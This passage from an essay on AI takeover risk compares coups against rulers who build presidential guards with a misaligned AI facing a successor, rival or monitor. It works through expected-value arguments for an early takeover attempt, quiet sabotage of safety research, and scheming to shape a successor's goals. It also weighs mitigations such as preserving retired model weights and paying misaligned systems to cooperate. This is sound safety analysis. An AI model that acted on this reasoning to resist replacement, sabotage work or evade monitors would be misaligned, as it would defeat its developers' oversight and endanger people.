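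A model acting preventively should be most likely to act when its opportunity is about to disappear and its successor has different goals. If it acts just as often when the opportunity will last and the successor shares its goals, a general dislike of being replaced or a habit of playing the role of a threatened employee would explain its behavior better. The test should also let the model object through proper channels and give it something to lose if its attempt fails, such as a continuing role after the successor arrives.

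This would need many more runs than most of these studies used. A model that sabotaged its successor 10% of the time would still produce 20 runs in a row without sabotage about 12% of the time. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate would take roughly 1,100 runs in each condition. Extra runs would not help if the models recognised the test, so researchers would also need to repeat some runs with the signals of test awareness suppressed, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

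## Could a successor AI system provoke a takeover attempt?

Nobody has shown that AI models facing replacement hurry because their chances are about to get worse, which is the part of the coup evidence that would matter most if it carried over to AI. For now, that claim rests on argument. It concerns a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it runs as follows:

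1. The incumbent system, the one now in use, expects a successor or rival system to end its influence.
2. Its chance of seizing power will be lower then than it is now.
3. It has no better way to pursue its goals.
4. It therefore makes an attempt early, at odds it would reject if it could safely wait.

The argument assumes that the system regards replacement as a loss, but not that it has feelings. Salib (2024) says in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that words such as "fear" can be read as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

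The most direct version of the argument is *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It points out that waiting is risky for an AI that wants to take over, because further training might change its goal, or its developers might drop it for a better model. The AI would have to weigh that risk against how much waiting would improve its chances. The first attempt might then come from a system that is weaker and easier to defeat than the one people worried about AI takeover often imagine, which hides its aims until it is sure to win.

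A hypothetical example shows how much the risk of replacement could matter. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of a successful takeover today and gains five percentage points a month, but each month there is also a 10% chance that its developers replace it. If failing is no worse for the system than being replaced, it does best to wait seven or eight months, until its chance of success is 45% or 50%. If the monthly chance of replacement is 30%, it does best to act after one month, with only a 15% chance of success.

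### Successors, rivals and monitors

A new AI system could threaten an incumbent in several ways, and they do not all resemble a presidential guard.

A successor AI system takes over the incumbent's work, and the incumbent leaves service. This is harsher than what most armies in the coup cases faced. Ghana, for example, would still have had an army if Nkrumah had finished building his guard. Replacing an AI system is more like dissolving an army and raising a new one, which Castro did in Cuba, but only after defeating the old army.

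A rival system that runs beside the incumbent and could check or replace it is the closest match to a presidential guard. The incumbent stays in use, but it no longer has sole access to important places and would have to overcome the rival to seize power. The rival would have to be controlled by different people and be able to stop the incumbent, so two models that merely compete for customers would not qualify.

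A monitoring system, which reads what the incumbent does and reports anything suspicious, is more like an intelligence service, such as the informers Keïta planted in Mali's army. De Bruin found that new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards have no clear effect. Monitors may not be the most provocative of the three, however, because a developer can switch one on without warning and it can start working immediately, so the incumbent has no period in which it can see the danger coming and still act freely. A monitor with the power to suspend the incumbent would be closer to a guard.

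Most of the published arguments are about successors, so the case that looks most like a presidential guard has received the least attention.

### Arguments from war

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard theory of war to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. Two sides are dividing a pot of resources. If each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%. In this theory, war happens when the two sides disagree about who would win, or when they cannot trust each other to keep to a deal.

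Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks trust would be especially difficult because AI systems keep improving. A stronger AI could reopen any bargain it had accepted when it was weaker. He therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining during a gradual shift in power, but that this is harder when the shift is sudden.

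In Goldstein's model, humanity is the declining side, so humans are the first to have a reason to strike early. That is closer to a ruler purging his officers than to an army staging a coup, though Goldstein adds that the AI might foresee the attack and strike first. In the coup argument, the declining side is the incumbent AI model, which is about to lose everything to its successor even if AI as a whole is getting stronger. Which description fits depends largely on whether the incumbent treats later models as allies or competitors.

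Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives reasons to expect competitors. He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips but learned to value bending metal into paper clips, a slightly different goal. If it trains a more capable version of itself with the same rewards, the new system might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. This would be a disaster for the first system, which would have reason to stop the second. The second would then have reason to destroy the first before it could act.

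Salib meant this to be mildly reassuring. If an AI cannot be sure that an improved version will share its goals, it has a reason not to build one, which makes runaway self-improvement less likely. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

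But human developers can build a successor without the incumbent AI's consent. If Salib is right about the incentives, the same reasons that make an AI less likely to improve itself would then give it a motive for sabotage or an early takeover attempt.

None of these writers bases an argument on coups. Joe Carlsmith's study of deceptive AI mentions them in passing, comparing the way a stable government gives people less reason to plan a coup with the way strong security gives an AI less reason to plan an escape. Goldstein relies on civil wars and wars between states. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes such a takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems", but uses "coup" only to describe the outcome.

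### When the successor has similar goals

An army seldom expects the guard that displaces it to defend the army's interests, but an AI system might reasonably expect its successor to do something similar for it. That expectation would weaken the first and third premises.

*How much overlap is there between the utility function of…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI system that knows a smarter model will replace it in about a year. If the two have identical goals, the current system should leave any takeover attempt to its successor, which is more likely to succeed. If their goals differ enough, it should attempt a takeover even with a poor chance of success.

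Suppose the successor has a 40% chance of taking over, and the world it would create is worth 10% as much to the incumbent as the incumbent's own ideal. Standing aside is then worth 0.4 × 0.1, or 4% of complete success, so a takeover attempt with a 5% chance of success would be better. If the successor's world is worth 50% as much, the attempt needs more than a 20% chance. If their goals are identical, it needs more than 40%.

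Carlsmith (2023) considers a similar case in *Scheming AIs*, where "scheming" means performing well in training in order to gain power later. He imagines three generations of one company's model, of which only the last will be able to escape human control. The first has little reason to scheme unless the third will share its goals. That could happen because similar training tends to produce similar goals, or because each generation helps train the next and shapes its goals. Carlsmith doubts the second would be easy, since the model would have to know how to influence its successor's goals and do so while people were watching.

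Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, also doubts that an incumbent AI could shape its successor's goals. If the developer failed to give the incumbent the goals the developer wanted, the incumbent will probably struggle to do better with its successor, especially in secret. The incumbent may not even have settled what it wants. The successor might instead reward the incumbent for past help, but the two cannot agree on terms in advance because the successor does not exist yet.

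Ghana offers a loose parallel. The army at first supplied the men for Nkrumah's guard and commanded it, and officers rebelled only after he took that control away. A successor that the incumbent AI had helped to shape might likewise seem less threatening to it than one built by a separate team with different methods, but that successor would be more dangerous for people if both systems were misaligned in the same way.

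Redwood Research notes that changing the training data between generations could make misaligned models less likely to share goals. That should discourage one generation from working secretly for the next, but it also gives each generation more reason to act before it is replaced. The LessWrong post suggests deliberately giving successive systems different goals and replacing them often, so that the first takeover attempt comes early and fails. This would be a reckless way to get a warning, because it works only if the attempt fails.

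### A guard grows slowly, but a model arrives finished

A new guard is weakest on the day a ruler creates it, because it still has to recruit, train and find weapons while the army watches. A successor AI system may be more capable than the incumbent from its first day in use, so there may be no equivalent of the seven months in Ghana when the guard had left army command but was not yet strong.

The dangerous period for AI would come earlier, between when the incumbent learns about the successor and when the successor starts work. During that time the successor may exist only as a plan or an unfinished training run, which could not defend its developers any more than Nkrumah's unformed battalions could defend him. Once the successor starts work, the incumbent might lose its access within an hour.

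So the difference does not remove the danger, and in one respect increases it. A ruler who expands a guard slowly can offer the officers modest concessions along the way, but a developer that replaces a model in a day leaves the incumbent unable to bargain afterwards, because it no longer has any influence.

Armies also last much longer than models. An officer may expect to spend decades in the same institution and has a reputation, friends and a pension to lose. AI companies routinely retire models, and a model can learn this from its training data. It would therefore learn much less from the announcement of a successor than the officers in Accra and Bamako learned from the rumours there. If replacement is always coming, a misaligned system has a reason to attempt a takeover at its first good opportunity, whether or not anyone has announced a date.

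*Preparing for a warning shot*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that frequent replacement makes clumsy or partial attempts more likely, because no single model can count on surviving until it is strong enough to win. It adds in a footnote that a model might prefer to influence the next generation if it were confident it could. Frequent replacement also gives each model less time to prepare. Kotoka and Afrifa had known each other and their troops for some time. A model that remembers nothing from one task to the next would find it hard to conspire at all.

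### Whether an attempt could pay

Most of the armies in this history could overthrow their governments whenever enough officers agreed. No AI system is known to have had that ability. According to Chin, the researchers at Palisade Research who ran the 2025 shutdown tests thought that models at the time could not plan well enough on their own to carry out a serious self-preservation strategy.

These limits are the strongest reason to doubt that a successor would provoke a takeover attempt, but they are temporary. The reason gets weaker as models improve, and models have improved since those tests.

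A weak AI system might still attempt a takeover and fail. If it expects to lose everything anyway, it has little to fear from failure, so even a tiny chance of success might seem worth taking. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says a system would have to weigh how much it wants the power on offer, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how good its best peaceful option is. A system that wants power may therefore still not try to take it, just as an employee with a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million may stay honest because she likes her job, thinks theft is wrong or does not want to spend her life on the run.

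An AI facing replacement might find peaceful options quite attractive. One reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?* replied that an AI could trade with people, ask for legal rights or publish arguments for its values, which might still influence people after it is replaced. For any system that is not much stronger than everyone else, these options seem more realistic than taking over the world. An army captain who expects to be imprisoned within days has no close equivalent.

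A weak system could also sabotage its developers' work without attempting a takeover. Redwood Research's main example is a fictional model in 2028 that wants power but realises it has no reasonable chance of getting it. Instead of attempting a takeover, it quietly sabotages safety research, and nine months later its company deploys a stronger misaligned model that does take over. If weak systems behave this way, introducing a successor would lead to hidden damage, which the coup comparison does little to predict.

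The argument therefore applies best to a fairly narrow group of systems, those with a real chance of taking over, goals that their successors do not share, and little hope of changing those successors. The coup cases suggest that introducing a check is safer before the incumbent meets these conditions. In Guinea and Sierra Leone, the rulers who built parallel forces and survived had first restricted most soldiers' access to ammunition or weapons.

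### Preserving retired models

If an AI system has reason to act early because it would lose everything when replaced, its developer can reduce what it would lose. Anthropic did something like this in November 2025, when it promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, though it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

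The objection to preserving a model's weights is that stored weights have no influence. A model that wants to change the world gains very little from being kept on a disk, just as a general retired on full pay no longer commands any troops. Preservation should help most with a system that objects to permanent deletion, but the argument about takeover mainly concerns systems that want to achieve something. The promise to preserve the weights also lasts only as long as the company that made it.

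Still, preserving a model costs little, and a developer can do it before the model leaves service, so it is easier to believe than a promise about what the company will do in ten years. It also allows for running the model again or compensating it later.

### Deals

Redwood Research proposes paying misaligned AI systems to cooperate. A company would donate money to an independent foundation, whose trustees would spend it on anything harmless the system wanted. In return, the system would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and help make its successors safe. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the system had complied.

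The deal is aimed at systems with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Suppose the payment is worth 5% as much to the system as complete control, and the system thinks there is a 40% chance that it will ever benefit. The deal is then worth 2% of complete control, twice as much as a takeover attempt with a 1% chance of success. A system with a 20% chance of success would turn it down. A deal is therefore most likely to work with the least dangerous systems, though their help might be very valuable if it exposed a stronger misaligned model.

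The main difficulty with such a deal is that the company, like a ruler bargaining with officers, cannot easily show that it will keep its promises. Once a system has admitted that it is misaligned, the company has what it wanted and could retrain it. The system may not even remember the negotiation. A larger offer can make up for some of the system's doubt, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous one is hard to believe.

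Enforceable rights might help. In AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib discusses letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring legal claims against people who wrongfully interfere with them. An AI is not currently a legal person, which is why Redwood Research's plan needs trustees. But property would also give a misaligned system resources, and a court order is of limited use to a model that its developer has already switched off.

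*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding the problem by prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon. A system might, for instance, point out a security flaw and receive its payment the same week. This seems more practical than a promise about the distant future. But a developer would most want the system to permanently give up trying to take over, and these deals leave that out because nobody can check it within a week.

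Paying for confessions could also encourage false ones. A harmless model might claim to be misaligned because it had read that such models get paid. Redwood Research would therefore pay only systems that really were scheming and could help, which requires the developer to distinguish them from the others.

### Saying less about replacement

A developer could also shorten the dangerous period by not telling the incumbent about its successor until shortly before the change, which would leave it little time to act. The coup evidence gives this some support, since plans for Nkrumah's extra battalions were circulating among his officers long before the battalions existed.

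It also shows why secrecy might fail. Those plans reached the officers anyway, and in Mali a rumour of arrests may have been enough to determine when the coup happened. An AI system that writes code and reads email inside its developer's offices would be well placed to notice a successor, particularly if it was helping to build one. Customers also need advance notice so they can move their work to the new model. Hearing nothing would not reassure a system that already expects routine replacement.

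The greater problem with hiding a replacement from a model is dishonesty, which will make it harder for the company to persuade later models that its promises are real. Redwood Research lists attempts to teach AI systems false facts among the practices that could damage people's credibility in negotiations. Many safety tests already involve lying to models about imminent shutdowns. Redwood Research suggests that companies might agree not to lie in messages that carry a special marker only they can produce, but that kind of trust would be hard to combine with secrecy about replacement.

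A developer could tell its models that it eventually replaces all of them and refuse to discuss the schedule, without denying that a successor exists or giving any other false answer. This would avoid the worst damage to trust and still limit the warning that a misaligned system receives. But a system with a reasonable objection to its successor, such as a safety flaw it has noticed, would also have less time to raise the objection.
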